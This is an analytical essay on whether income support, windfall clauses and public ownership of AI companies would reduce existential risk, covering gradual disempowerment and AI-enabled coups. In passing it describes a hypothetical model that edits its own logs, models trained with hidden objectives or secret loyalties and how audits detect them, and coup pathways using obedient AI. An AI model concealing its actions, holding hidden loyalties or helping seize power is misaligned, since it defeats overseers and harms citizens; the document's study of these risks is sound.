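Writing safety rules before an emergency and enforcing them against very profitable companies both take political backing. Social democrats hope that income support and public ownership would help build that backing, as well as spread the wealth from AI. Some people who want stricter safety laws suspect that these plans are a distraction.

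### Fairness and safety are separate claims

Supporters of welfare policy for the AI age often claim both that giving everybody some of the money would make a world with AGI fairer and that it would make catastrophe less likely. The first claim can be true while the second is false. If a government gave every citizen $20,000 a year and nothing else changed, people would be much better off, but the total risk of catastrophe in the earlier numerical example would still be about 12.5%.

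Income support or public ownership lowers existential risk only if it changes what somebody does with AI. For example, it might lead a company to cancel a project, or voters to accept a law that slows the technology down. The exception is when it prevents permanent poverty or powerlessness, which could itself count as an existential catastrophe through gradual disempowerment.

### The windfall clause

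In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "windfall clause", a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. Companies would sign while a windfall still looked unlikely and the promise cost them little. In one illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on annual profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion and the company earned $2 trillion, it would owe

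$$0.01 \times \$0.9\ \text{trillion} + 0.20 \times \$1\ \text{trillion} = \$209\ \text{billion}$$

OpenAI had adopted something similar a year earlier. It capped its first investors' return at 100 times their money and promised anything above that to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it dropped the cap and moved to ordinary shares, which suggests that a company may abandon such a promise before it has to pay out large sums. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the company. Its *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* now lists windfall mechanisms among the ideas worth testing.

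### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in 2026

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) presents ideas that the company calls "intentionally early and exploratory". The best known is a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. According to The Decoder, the fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and the wider economy. OpenAI did not say how big the fund would be, who would pay into it or who would run it. In *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, the company has since announced further research, including a comparison of wealth funds with employee ownership and other models.

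In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea that leading AI companies should each give 5% of their equity to US funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). By October the offer was in doubt. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, mentions a press report that Altman had privately rejected such a plan, and quotes President Trump as saying he "might" take a stake.

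Anthropic's proposal is more detailed. In June Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework that ties the response to the unemployment rate:

| Tier | Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Investment accounts for all citizens, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for keeping workers |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, monthly payments to people who have used them up, rules on the pace of displacement |
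| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, with a basic income, wealth funds and new taxes as candidates |

American research suggests that wage insurance gets people back to work and pays for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts, but Anthropic acknowledges that studies from Canada and Germany are less encouraging. The company says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the third tier. Sanders's bill therefore overstates Anthropic's support when it lists the company among those who have proposed a sovereign wealth fund. Anthropic had earlier included such funds in a list of ideas for scenarios with dramatic job losses, but warned that the ideas were not necessarily its own positions.

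The most interesting measure for existential risk, in the second tier, is regulation of how quickly firms replace workers with AI. Anthropic would support it if it applied to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. But such a rule would limit the use of AI in offices and factories without limiting research on more capable models. Unemployment is also a poor warning sign of the gravest dangers, since a company could automate its research and lose control of the resulting models while unemployment stood at 5%.

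### Half of the largest AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would require large AI companies to pay a one-time tax in stock, leaving a public fund with half of their shares. The tax would apply to businesses with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI models, AI data centers, the chips inside them or advanced robotics. A company with other lines of business would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days. For AI models, the bill uses the same compute threshold as the EU, 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but requires the Treasury to adjust it every year as training becomes more efficient, so it would not go out of date as quickly as California's threshold.

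Companies would have to pay with new shares. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 and give them to the Treasury. This would reduce the existing owners' stake from 100% to 50%.

Senator Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* puts the fund's value at $7 trillion and promises that a 5% yearly dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. With about 340 million people, that is correct:

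$$0.05 \times \$7\ \text{trillion} = \$350\ \text{billion}, \qquad \frac{\$350\ \text{billion}}{340\ \text{million}} \approx \$1{,}030$$

Congress would have to approve the money each year, and it could spend it on health care, housing or education instead of checks. Even if all of it went to checks, they would come to $1,030 a year, or about $86 a month, which would not replace anyone's wages. A basic income of $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, so at the same 5% rate the fund would have to be worth about $82 trillion.

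It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Cameron points out that technology companies pay very small dividends because they reinvest their profits. If the companies did pay enough to give the fund $350 billion, they would have to pay the private owners of the other half just as much, a total of $700 billion a year. The fund could sell shares instead, although the bill provides that no payout can require a sale. Selling 5% of its shares every year would reduce the public's holding after ten years to

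$$50\% \times 0.95^{10} \approx 30\%$$

The first sale would reduce the fund's holding to 47.5%, ending its guaranteed power to block a shareholder vote, because the private owners could outvote it by acting together. Cameron concludes that the public can use the shares for either control or income, but not sustainably for both.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it passed, companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

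### What the fund's commission could block

A seven-member commission would run the fund. The president would choose the members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The commissioners would vote the public's shares and name directors to each company's board. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders writes that he expects these directors to fill half the seats.

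The bill gives the commission five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It does not list the projects that the commission may veto. The directors could pursue these goals even if this reduced the company's profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it. In practice, they could therefore block anything that needs the approval of the board or the shareholders. At most companies this includes mergers, very large investments and the choice of a chief executive.

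Under ordinary company law a tied vote fails, so half of the board can block a proposal but can't pass one. Suppose the fund owned half of Tamarack, the invented company whose model edited its own logs. If Tamarack's managers asked the board for $20 billion to build a data center for automated research, the public directors could refuse. To shut down the model after learning about the logs, they would need at least one vote from the other directors. Unlike California's officials, they wouldn't have to wait for a report, because directors are normally entitled to see a company's internal records.

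The commission's members might not understand those records. The official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes a seat on the commission for someone with expertise in AI safety, but the bill itself requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI. A former sales executive of an AI company might therefore qualify after two years away from the industry.

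### Less unrest during the transition

Income support could reduce existential risk by limiting political unrest as AI takes over people's jobs. A government facing riots has less attention for AI safety, and its leaders have an excuse to claim emergency powers, which obedient AI could then help them keep.

There is good historical evidence that taking support away causes political instability. *Austerity and Anarchy* (Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth, 2020) examined 25 European countries between 1919 and 2008 and found that cuts in government spending tended to bring more demonstrations, riots and attempted revolutions. Gregori Galofré-Vilà and colleagues (2021) found that the Nazi vote in the early 1930s rose more in the German districts hit hardest by spending cuts and tax increases. This suggests that timely support would prevent some unrest, though it might work less well for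 people who had permanently lost their occupation.

There is much less evidence for the next step, from unrest to existential catastrophe. Most countries that suffer riots do not become dictatorships, and no dictatorship has yet had AI that could replace its soldiers. The argument has not been tested with AI either, since the Congressional Research Service found no evidence that AI had caused widespread disruption to the labor market as of July 2026. So although there is fairly strong evidence that income support affects unrest, there is only weak evidence that it affects human survival.

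The speed of income support would matter a great deal. According to Anthropic's framework, many American states took months during the pandemic to pay emergency unemployment benefits through outdated computer systems, and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Anthropic suggests benefits that expand automatically when unemployment rises, and the same remedy of automatic triggers applies to slow safety laws.

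### Less desperation to deploy AI quickly

Companies building AGI hurry because they fear a rival will build it first, and a basic income does not reduce that fear. A government, by contrast, may have less reason to gamble on dangerous technology for the sake of growth if its country can already feed and house everyone.

Sharing the winner's profits among the competitors might reduce existential risk by making it less bad to lose the race to build AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, supports this with a mathematical model in which teams choose how careful to be while racing. In the model, the more each team minds another team winning, the less careful it is.

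A simplified version with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Two companies are racing. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning and the chance of disaster is 5%. By cutting corners, one company can raise its own chance of winning to 60%, but the chance of disaster goes up to 10%. Let winning be worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's victory *v*. If *p* is the company's chance of winning and *d* the chance of disaster, it expects

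$$(1-d)\,\bigl(p + (1-p)\,v\bigr)$$

| Value of a rival's victory (*v*) | If careful | If cutting corners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.475 | 0.540 |
| 0.8 | 0.855 | 0.828 |
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.900 |

When *v* is 0, losing the race is as bad for the company as a disaster, so it cuts corners on safety. Being careful is the better choice for the company only when *v* is above about 0.57, which means it would have to receive more than half as much from a rival's victory as from its own. None of the 2026 proposals would give private shareholders close to that much.

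The Sanders fund would own half of every large American AI company, so it would gain the same amount whichever of them won. Its *v* is 1, and it would prefer caution even if it cared only about money. This is probably the best safety argument for public ownership, but the bill partly undermines it. To protect competition, the bill forbids the commission to use its votes in rival companies in any way that has the effect of coordinating their competitive conduct. This might well make a joint decision to slow down illegal.

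The American Action Forum, which opposes the bill, doubts that anyone could enforce the ban on coordination when every public director has the same goals. There is some evidence that companies with the same owners compete less, even without an explicit agreement. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) estimated that common ownership of American airlines had raised ticket prices by 3% to 7%, though other economists dispute the result. Weaker competition would harm passengers, but it might be an improvement among AI companies racing toward superintelligence. The argument for AI is theoretical and relies on analogy, and it would not apply to foreign competitors in which the fund had no shares.

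### Voters who can afford a slowdown

People worried about next month's rent may have little interest in a law that protects them against a remote catastrophe. Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen (2011) found that when unemployment rose in an American state, its residents searched online less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". If worry about income also reduces concern about AI's long-term risks, then income support should increase that concern.

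A more direct example is Spain, where the government agreed with the unions in 2018 to close most of the country's coal mines in return for early retirement, retraining and investment in mining areas. Diane Bolet, Fergus Green and Mikel González-Eguino found in *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (2024) that the governing party then gained nearly two percentage points in coal-mining towns compared with similar places. Compensation had let the government close a harmful industry without losing the workers' votes.

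But closing a coal mine destroys jobs, while slowing AI might save them. A worker who expects a machine to take her job already has a reason to support a slowdown, and paying her an income could weaken that support. The people who would need compensation are those who gain from fast AI, such as data center builders and anyone whose pension depends on technology stocks. Spanish miners also received their compensation because the mines were closing, whereas a dividend from AI profits would shrink if AI slowed down. Wage insurance or a basic income funded by general taxes would have less of this problem.

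Polling so far is about ownership. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports a Verasight survey of 1,690 American adults in which 69% supported forcing AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a public fund. Support is high for an idea that was on the fringe of politics a year earlier, although she cautions that the wording of the question can affect the answer. The result shows that people like the idea of owning a share of AI, but it provides little evidence about whether they would vote for slower AI once they had one. There is moderate evidence from other industries that income security helps voters accept safety measures, but the effect may not be in the same direction for AI.

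### Public shareholders with a veto

A veto is the only part of these proposals that could directly stop a dangerous project, but the most relevant precedent is discouraging. In 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI, and its directors had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. That November they dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to remove him but could not keep the company together without him.

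The public directors in Sanders's bill would have government backing, so employees might find it harder to leave. Employees would also have fewer places to go, because the fund would have directors on every large company's board. Still, a director who blocked a popular product would face the same pressure from staff, customers and private shareholders as OpenAI's board did, and also from voters waiting for their dividend.

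A government can hold a veto over a company's decisions without owning half of it. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the Trump administration took a single "golden share", which gives it a say over certain decisions, such as closing plants. A few months later, the administration used this power to stop the company from ending steel processing at a plant in Illinois. Congress could create a golden share in each frontier AI company, with a veto over training runs above a set size or over the use of models in automated research. The share would pay no dividend, so it would give the government no financial reason to approve these activities. It would in effect be a license requirement, and its usefulness would depend on the people who decided when to use the veto.

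The evidence for public ownership is mixed. Governments have used their shareholdings to block business decisions, but have not yet used them to block a dangerous AI project.

### A check does not restrain a machine

Paying the public a dividend would not stop an AI system that is acting against its operators' wishes. Income support can't correct a system's goals or improve the tests for deception. In the earlier example, where loss of control accounted for 6 percentage points of risk, a basic income would not directly reduce those 6 points.

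Defenders can reply that they hope income support will provide time, which researchers could use to make AI safer. Amodei also values policy on jobs mainly for the time it provides, but he wants society to use that time to work out how people can find meaning and purpose without work. Technical safety research would need its own funding and deadline, and a welfare program guarantees neither. A two-year delay would be worth very little if companies spent it making their models more capable but no easier to control.

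### A state that lives on AI profits

The most serious objection to public ownership is that it could make the government want faster AI. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and notes that even a small stake would give the government a financial incentive to help the company grow. Sanders's fund would extend that incentive to every household. If a safety agency halted frontier training and AI shares lost half their value, the fund would shrink by $3.5 trillion and the yearly check would drop from about $1,030 to $515. Few politicians would want to defend that loss before an election.

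Alaska, whose oil fund Sanders cites as a model, shows how attached voters become to such payments. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the yearly dividend by about half to help balance the budget. He became deeply unpopular and dropped his 2018 reelection campaign. Mike Dunleavy won the election after promising to restore the full dividend.

Governments also tend to be worse at regulating what they own. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, 2016) found that publicly owned power plants and water utilities broke American environmental laws more often than private ones and were less likely to be penalized. Taking revenue from a private industry can create a similar conflict of interest. Before the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, the federal Minerals Management Service both collected the government's offshore oil revenue and policed rig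 safety. The government broke up the agency afterwards.

Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute argues in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the government buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them, and can't do so neutrally if it also owns them. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that this conflict of interest is part of a fund's appeal to the companies, because the fund may protect them from regulation and competition. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public stakes for their "civic dividends", which they think critics overlook.

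One reply is that the government already has this conflict of interest. A 21% corporate tax gives it about a fifth of companies' taxable profits but no votes on their boards. Public ownership increases the conflict but also gives the government some control. By this reasoning, Altman's suggestion of a 5% stake is the worst of the options for safety, because the government would have a reason to want high profits and almost no say in how the companies made them.

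Diversification is a better answer. Norway's fund, which Zuckerman describes, invests oil revenue in thousands of companies around the world, so the country depends less on oil as the fund grows. Sanders's fund would instead keep its wealth in AI. OpenAI's proposed fund would also own shares in the rest of the economy, so a halt to AI research would reduce the dividend less. A separate safety agency, with its own budget and no duty to protect the fund's value, would also help. Neither measure would remove the temptation completely, because the same Congress would set the agency's budget and spend the dividend.

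### Redistribution in place of safety law

Companies might also offer to share their profits so that legislators don't regulate the technology. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a ‘New Deal’*, reports this complaint about OpenAI's paper from Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment. Leicht wrote that such enormous changes to society would not happen by themselves, and that publishing a vague list of them was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He thought the industry would do better to spend its lobbying money on the agenda.

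OpenAI's record partly supports the complaint. Its paper recommends audits and incident reports, which were also in California's SB 1047. According to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's new industrial policy for the intelligence age is a policymercial*, OpenAI opposed that bill and lobbied Governor Newsom to veto it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Goldman that several of the paper's safety ideas were good. But he also pointed to Leading the Future, a political group whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It was campaigning against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wrote New York's RAISE Act.

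Welfare policy doesn't have to weaken safety law. Amodei published his plan for income support together with his plan for mandatory tests and a government power to block models, and Sanders's bill would not weaken any safety law. But the two do compete for time, since Congress passes few major laws and a party that has just won a large AI dividend may feel that it has dealt with AI. Legislators could guard against this by putting both in one bill, so that a company that wanted credit for the dividend would have to accept the tests.

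### Whether relief would weaken the demand for limits

Anger about lost jobs could help bring about stricter limits on AI, perhaps even a ban, and income support might calm that anger too soon. *Costly Jobs* (2011), Yotam Margalit's study of American elections, found that voters turned against the president in places that lost jobs to foreign competition, but less so where more of the workers received federal assistance. The assistance made it easier for the government to continue with free trade. Support for workers displaced by AI could likewise make it easier to continue with AI.

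Amodei thinks public hostility to data centers is largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties about AI, and he expects those anxieties to keep surfacing in such forms until people hear convincing answers. If he is right, good economic policy would reduce opposition to building the data centers that frontier models need.

However, relief does not always quiet people. Otto von Bismarck introduced health insurance for German workers in 1883, partly to draw them away from the socialists, but the socialists' share of the vote rose from 6% in 1881 to 20% in 1890 and 35% in 1912. People with some security may have more time and confidence to organize, and they can make demands with less fear of being fired.

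Anger is also hard to direct toward reducing existential risk. Opposition to a data center might save a town from higher electricity bills while the company builds the same computers in another state. A government that withheld help to keep people angry would be harming them for an uncertain benefit, and they might not direct their anger at AI companies. The Germans who suffered most from the spending cuts of the early 1930s had good reason to be angry with their government, and many of them voted for the Nazi Party, which then abolished free elections.

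## Whether citizens keep political power once their labour is not needed

Every policy described so far assumes that voters can make a government act against powerful interests. Politicians have to fear losing the next election if they let a safety law lapse. If AI weakened voters' control over the state, the law could remain in place but go unenforced. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue that even technical safety work depends on healthy institutions, because somebody has to decide what counts as safe and hold developers to it. They think the damage can begin well before AI replaces workers. For example, officials often judge how strongly people feel about a proposal by the number and quality of letters they receive, but they learn much less from them once AI can write a thoughtful letter for anybody in seconds.

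### Why governments need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* starts from the observation that the economy, culture and the state give people much of what they want, although nothing guarantees that they will. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because the systems can't run without human workers. This second kind of influence is easy to underrate because no society has ever been without it.

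A government needs its citizens' taxes, and much of that money comes from work. According to Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, taxes on employment made up about 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% in Britain. A government that depends on taxing wages has a selfish reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed. It also needs soldiers, and has sometimes had to make political concessions to get them. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that countries that raised mass armies in the First World War increased taxes on the rich much more than countries that did not. A government also needs officials, who can leak documents or refuse orders.

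The next premise is that AI could replace all three. If American wages fell by half and tax rates stayed the same, the government would lose about a third of its revenue, and its other taxes would have to bring in twice as much to fill the gap. Workers would then supply about a third of its revenue instead of two thirds. The state could also come to depend less on workers while their pay rose, so they might not notice the change at first. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialized economies, technology that reduced workers' share of income would raise their wages.

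*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the economy, culture and government would drift away from what people want, and that AI would follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. A company that profits from an addictive app, for example, could use AI to make it more addictive. Losing influence in one area would also weaken people's influence in the others. Companies that no longer needed workers would have more money for lobbying, AI-written media could persuade people that handing over decisions was progress, and a government that depended on those companies' taxes would find it hard to refuse their demands. Eventually, people might be unable to influence events or even get what they need to survive.

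The weakest step in the argument is from losing economic influence to losing political influence, because people who lose their jobs keep their votes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds to worries about disempowerment by arguing that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The end of conscription in the United States in 1973 offers a test of whether that is enough. Elections carried on as before, and although the top rate of income tax has fallen from 70% then to 37% today, there were many reasons for that. The test is only partial, because the government still needed its citizens' taxes throughout.

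### The comparison with oil

The Intelligence Curse, an April 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares income from AI to income from oil. Its name comes from the "resource curse", the theory that countries rich in minerals tend to do worse in the long run, which the economist Paul Krugman calls "familiar though controversial". A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource, so it gains little by educating its people. Drago and Laine expect a government that lives on AI companies' taxes to lose interest in schools for the same reason. They suggest tracking where government revenue comes from. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

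However, living standards vary enormously among oil states. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed desperately poor. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI by the amount of text it processes, therefore wrongly lists Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

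*The Intelligence Curse* draws on research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers buy off their people with public services when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, came to power during a rebellion. Omanis received clinics and schools, but they did not gain the power to remove him. A ruler with robot soldiers and good surveillance would have less to fear from a revolt, and so less reason to provide such services.

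Norway is a hopeful example because it stayed democratic after becoming rich from oil. When it discovered oil in the 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a free press. Its public fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The United States and the members of the European Union would also be established democracies when AGI arrives. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes after the oil was found, so Norway's experience doesn't show what happens when a democracy no longer needs its workers.

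Timor-Leste is a closer test of whether democracy can survive when a government doesn't rely mainly on taxing its citizens. Oil and gas have paid for most of its government budget for nearly two decades, yet it still holds competitive elections, and governments lose them. This shows that democracy doesn't automatically collapse under these conditions, though one small country isn't enough to prove that other democracies would survive.

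Researchers also disagree about whether oil makes governments more authoritarian. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) studied countries as far back as 1800 and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to do so. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that a link appears after about 1980, once governments had nationalized foreign oil companies and begun to keep the income themselves. If they are right, the danger of authoritarianism is greatest when the state collects the money directly. That would be a reason to prefer shares that citizens own themselves over a public wealth fund that politicians control.

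Drago and Laine think AI could be worse for citizens than oil. Oil states still need people to run the ministries and the army, and they know the oil will run out, which is why Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries. A state that relied on AI would not need those people, and its AI would not run out. But AI could be less harmful in one respect, because oil states can sell to foreigners, while AI companies would sell largely to people whose wages they had eliminated. Drago and Laine reply that companies and governments could trade mostly with each other and leave out ordinary consumers, which is possible but speculative.

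### A sudden seizure of power

A small group could also use AI to take power quickly and on purpose. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed many people to cooperate. On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got in anyway and voted against the decree less than three hours after he declared it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

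Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a coup needs 20 commanders, and that each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, which would be enough to stop it. If AI replaces 18 of them, the chance of success changes from

$$0.9^{20} \approx 12\% \quad \text{to} \quad 0.9^{2} = 81\%$$

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty to himself into systems that the army later adopts. Or a few people could have sole access to models far better than anyone else's at strategy and hacking.

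One set of proposals would have developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, even if the order comes from the president or the company's chief executive. Outside auditors would check the systems for secret loyalties, and the legislature and courts would have access to models as good as the executive branch's. No small group would control most of a country's military AI.

Secret loyalties in an AI model can be hard to detect. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its training data or internal workings, failed. A law that required such audits would have to give auditors access to a model's training data or internal workings. It would also have to cover military systems, which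 governments tend to keep secret.

These safeguards would do little about gradual disempowerment. If a company's AI lawfully served its shareholders, an auditor would find no hidden loyalty and the AI would have no illegal orders to refuse.

### A state that is too strong or too weak

Taking AI away from potential plotters could itself leave too much power with the government. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, analyze this problem with the "narrow corridor", an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. A free country needs a state strong enough to protect people's rights and a society strong enough to restrain the state. On one side of the corridor is a "despotic Leviathan" that crushes society, and on the other is an "absent Leviathan" that can't keep order. (Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.)

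AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. A government could use AI to monitor every camera and payment, then punish every small offense. Bullock and colleagues give a mild example from 2022, when American regulators had Tesla recall software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty intersections, as human drivers often do. Many laws are bearable only because officials overlook minor violations. AI that replaced those officials might also lack the professional loyalties that make some of them resist a bad order.

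Companies and criminals could use AI to hide their money or invent identities, and billions of AI agents could do business too fast for any regulator to follow. People would then turn to whoever could protect them, which might be an AI company.

This makes policy difficult because a remedy for one danger can worsen the other. Checking the identity of everyone who uses a powerful model reduces the risk of a biological attack, but it also gives the government a record of what its critics ask. Bullock and colleagues suggest encryption methods that let officials check one fact about a person without seeing the rest, along with human oversight of automated agencies and new ways for citizens to take part. They point to Community Notes on the social network X, which attaches a correction to a post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it useful. This is a good example of software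 that helps a large public reach a judgment, but changing what a government does is much harder than correcting a post.

### Concentrated wealth and competition policy

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes how a democracy might lose control to its AI companies. He presents this as a worst case, not a forecast. Governments that fear China and badly need economic growth exempt the companies from rules on land, energy and data. The companies use this advantage to buy up other industries and become entangled with the military. Eventually they can punish a country or a rival firm by withholding AI, much as workers in a general strike withhold their labour.

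He also expects the rich to lose their reasons to share. Western countries built welfare states partly because they feared revolution and needed productive workers. If AI and robots did the work and the fighting, he argues, elites would have no incentive to support a basic income and might undo older reforms such as public education. People might also stop learning difficult skills AI already had, making themselves easier to replace.

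Carvalho calls competition policy a "critical tool" against this. A competition authority could block mergers between AI companies and their suppliers, or require a company to sell access to its models on equal terms. In the baseline of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the owners of AI receive about an eighth of everything the economy produces. If they can charge more as everyone comes to depend on them, their share rises to about a quarter. If AI also takes over a growing part of the rest of the economy, their share approaches half. The simulation does not model rival AI companies, so it can't show how much of this increase a competition authority would prevent.

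Competition might survive without much help. Carvalho thinks the danger would shrink if advanced AI were cheap to build, which he considered much more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong free model in January 2025. Open-weight models are only a little behind the best closed ones at hacking, which supports his view, though a lead of a few months could be decisive in an intelligence explosion.

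Even perfect competition would not restore workers' bargaining power, because it would make AI cheaper and give employers even more reason to use it. Carvalho acknowledges that only the first part of his story, about market power, depends on AI companies being sheltered from rivals. Competition also encourages developers to cut corners on safety. The better argument for competition policy is that it spreads power among companies, so a president planning a coup would need the help of several instead of one. But the policy requires officials willing to act against companies that the army relies on.

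### Income that a government can stop paying

Retired people are the best evidence that citizens can keep political power without working. Most have no employer to strike against and are too old for the army, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. Andrea Campbell found in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the American public pension, helped make older people unusually active in politics by giving them the means to take part and a benefit to defend. A basic income might do the same for everyone else. But pensioners live in a country that still runs on other people's work, including that of the officials who count their votes, most of whom expect to retire one day.

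*Gradual Disempowerment* warns that redistribution can also give the state power over the people it supports, since a government that pays everyone's income can threaten to stop. People may have little legal claim to such payments. After Alaska's oil dividend was cut in 2016, a state senator and two former senators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017 because the state constitution protects the fund that pays the dividend but does not entitle anyone to a yearly check.

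No right is completely safe from a determined government, but some are much harder to remove than others:

| What citizens have | Who could take it away |
|---|---|
| A yearly dividend | The legislature or the governor, in a single budget |
| A basic income set by an ordinary law | The legislature, by repealing the law |
| A constitutional right to an income | A large majority, or judges who stop enforcing it |
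| Shares in their own names | The legislature, if the courts allow it |
| Work that others need | No official, but AI could make it worthless |

Shares in people's own names are better than a dividend, because the owners can sell or vote them without asking anyone. But the owners still depend on the state to enforce their property rights. Someone who lives entirely on savings can't recover from a confiscation by earning more, as a worker could. Shares also spread power only if many people own them, and today the rich own most of them.

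Constitutional rights depend on officials who obey the courts. If AI systems ran a government's agencies and took orders only from the president, the president could continue a policy after a judge declared it illegal. Legislatures could require that government AI obey court orders directly and that independent auditors test whether it does. This would keep some of the protection that conscientious officials now provide.

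Citizens can best demand such protections while employers still need their labour. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike for nearly five months and won limits on the use of AI in scripts. American dockworkers struck the following year and gained protection against fully automated equipment, but not the complete ban on automation they wanted. Their contract runs only until 2030, when they may have less bargaining power. *Position* similarly argues that legislatures should tax AI before governments lose their reason to look after displaced workers.

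### Doubts about the mechanism and its permanence

Davidson thinks AI-assisted coups are a serious danger but is much less worried about gradual disempowerment. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he argues that if people stop earning wages, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are also people. If AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax it. He therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people unless the AI itself pursues the wrong goals. He guesses that everyone losing power to well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, because the few dozen people who run the leading companies and states should be able to see the danger with the help of honest AI advisers and agree to avoid it.

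He is probably right that somebody would stay in charge for a long time, though leaders can keep their formal authority after losing real power. Britain's king still signs every law without deciding any of them, and the human leaders of an AI-run state might end up in the same position. But British kings did not give up power easily. One was executed after a civil war and another fled the country, so a president might also resist. Ordinary citizens would be just as powerless if a few hundred people permanently controlled everything as they would be if AI did.

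Davidson also thinks people can wait and respond to the problems of gradual disempowerment as they appear, because by then they will understand the problems better and have powerful AI to help. This is a good reason to put off writing detailed laws for an economy that doesn't exist yet, but not to put off protecting elections and courts, which people would need in order to respond.

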